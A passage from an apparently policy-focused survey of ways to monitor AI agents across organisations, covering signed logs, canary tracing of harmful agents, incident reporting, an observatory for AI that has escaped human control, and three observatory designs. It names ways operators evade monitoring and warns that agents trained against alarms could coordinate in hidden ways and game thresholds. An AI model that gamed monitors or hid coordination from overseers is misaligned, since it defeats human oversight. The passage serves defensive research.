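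Reid and colleagues (2026) treat shared monitoring as feasible where organisations accept common rules, as in a marketplace. Each participant would sign records of its own agents' actions and add them to a log that nobody could alter unnoticed. A signature would prove that the participant vouched for the record, but not that the record was true. Participants would also have to report incidents to one another, and the marketplace would watch for patterns across all agents and suspend trading if necessary.

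According to the same framework, no platform on the open Internet sits between all the participants, so nobody is in a position to run a monitor or responsible for running one. Methods for combining partial data from volunteers are at an early stage.

A different approach leaves the records where they are and searches them when something goes wrong. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to trace a harmful agent to the account behind it:

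1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, prepares a set of distinctive signals called canaries. One might be an unusual reference code in a support message.
2. It secretly picks some of them, places them where the agent will read them, and notes the time.
3. It sends the chosen canaries and a narrow time window to the company that hosts the language model.
4. The company searches its logs for model calls that contain enough of them, and identifies the matching account.

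An operator could defeat a simple code by rewriting everything before the model reads it, so Chocron and colleagues also use semantic canaries, such as a particular combination of topic and tone that the agent needs to do its task. In their experiments on real agents, simple codes worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and semantic canaries still worked after rewriting.

The method would suit decoys well. Its hardest condition to meet is that the authorised body must be able to send text to the agent, and a decoy tool does this with every reply. The decoy's operator could then learn, through an authorised request, whether a thousand suspicious calls came from a thousand accounts or from one.

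However, the method cannot trace agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. It also needs logs, and Chan and colleagues wrote in a 2024 paper that some vendors let business customers turn logging off, or keep the logs for only a few days.

Incident reports could cover some of what logs miss. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, organisations that deal with a locally run agent may be the only outsiders who can report on it. The paper suggests that agents could also file reports themselves, although existing systems accept reports only from people. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) asked 23 experts from universities and industry what a report on an agent security incident should contain, and drew up a preliminary scheme. It argues that many incidents will remain hard to reproduce unless reports describe the agent's autonomy, its memory, the tasks it delegated and its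 interactions with other agents.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes a broader, shared capability to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. Governments, AI safety institutes, universities and individuals would contribute evidence from public sources, such as unusual market activity and signs of heavy computing at large data centres. The paper states that public sources alone would not be enough. It also describes language models as necessary for sorting the data, so the observatory would have to check its tools for the kind of errors Wijk and colleagues found in theirs.

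### Objections and replies

**Privacy.** If agents do people's shopping and correspondence, a record of the agents' activity would also record much of their users' lives. Chan and colleagues raised this objection to their own proposals in 2024. They suggest giving most readers only totals, removing names from more detailed records, and requiring a specific reason for access to records that identify people. Users could also appoint a data trust to decide on their behalf.

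These measures would help, but they would also remove useful detail. Daily totals might show that something was spreading, but would not show who passed it to whom. Even metadata alone can be sensitive, since messaging a debt adviser's agent reveals something about the sender.

**Surveillance and concentrated power.** A handful of companies provide most cloud computing, and the 2024 paper concedes that monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Governments might also demand the data for other purposes. In response, the paper proposes starting with voluntary standards, requiring identifiers only for dangerous tools, and focusing on businesses more than individuals.

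*Signals in the Noise* proposes a role for independent organisations such as METR that can work with laboratories and governments "without being captured by either". The conditions attached to METR's work at OpenAI illustrate how difficult it is to maintain that independence in practice.

**Competition.** If important services accepted only agents with certain identifiers, users might have to buy from the few companies that could issue them. Chan and colleagues suggested free, open-source identifiers and a non-profit issuer like Let's Encrypt. Two years later, Reid and colleagues reported that the technical standards were mature but no widely trusted issuer existed.

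Pooling records could also harm competition, because companies that could see one another's transactions in near real time would find it easier to keep prices high. A neutral host could reduce this risk by publishing delayed totals, but the delay would make the data less useful for early warning.

A malicious operator can evade an observatory by running a model privately, leaving off the identifier or creating many identities. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could link the more than 1.5 million agents registered on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, or about 88 agents per person. Counting accounts there would be even less reliable than counting the source addresses of a worm.

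Monitoring can also change the behavior it measures. Reid and colleagues warn that training agents to avoid a monitor's alarms could teach them to coordinate in hidden ways. They recommend keeping some alarm thresholds secret so agents cannot game them.

The usual reply is that most agents use hosted models and commercial services, where evasion is inconvenient. This is reasonable for accidents, because a company whose agent malfunctions had no reason to hide the agent beforehand. It is weaker for crime, because a determined attacker will put up with some inconvenience.

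**False and leaked reports.** *Infrastructure for AI Agents* and *Beyond Predictable Paths* warn that attackers could abuse a reporting system. Agents can write convincing false reports in large numbers and distract investigators from real incidents. A genuine report, if leaked, may reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. Linking reporters to real identities would discourage floods of false reports but might also discourage whistleblowers. Confidential reporting, which aviation uses, could help if the host checks identities and keeps them private.

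### Three designs compared

The proposals suggest three kinds of observatory, which would record different things:

| | Decoys | Public record of registrations and changes | Pooled message metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would record | The full text of messages to decoys, especially untargeted attacks | New agents and tools, new versions and changes of owner | Who contacted whom, when, and whether the message arrived |
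| Would miss | Traffic between established partners or inside a company | How agents use a tool, and anything that nobody registers | The meaning of messages, non-members' traffic, and coordination without messages |
| Would require | Convincing decoys and an estimate of how often agents choose them | Registries that publish every change with its time and a signature | Shared identifiers and formats, legal agreements and many members |

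A public record of tool registrations would be the closest equivalent to a route collector. Developers list their tools in a registry so that strangers can find them, just as networks announce their routes so that others can reach them. One complete copy of a registry's changes would cover the whole registry without collecting any private messages. Analysts could apply tests like those used to detect route hijacks, such as checking whether a popular tool has suddenly changed its publisher.

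Such a record would have captured the infected packages that the npm worm published in September 2025. An analyst might have noticed unrelated developers releasing similar changes within a short time. But the record would not show that an attacker had taken over the server behind a tool, because the listing and version number would stay the same while the tool's replies began to carry malicious instructions.

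Decoys could fill part of that gap by regularly calling listed tools and comparing the replies. The public record would give researchers a list of endpoints, so they could at least calculate what share of one registry their decoys made up. Neither design requires companies to hand over their customers' data.

Of the three, only pooled metadata could follow a worm from agent to agent, but it would be by far the hardest to set up. It could have revealed the message board in July 2026 only if it had included OpenAI's internal records, and OpenAI's staff already knew about the board by then. A marketplace or payment network would be the easiest place to try it, because the operator already receives the transactions and can set the rules for taking part. The results would describe only that service, and researchers could not scale them up to all agents without knowing what share of agents' activity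 took place there.
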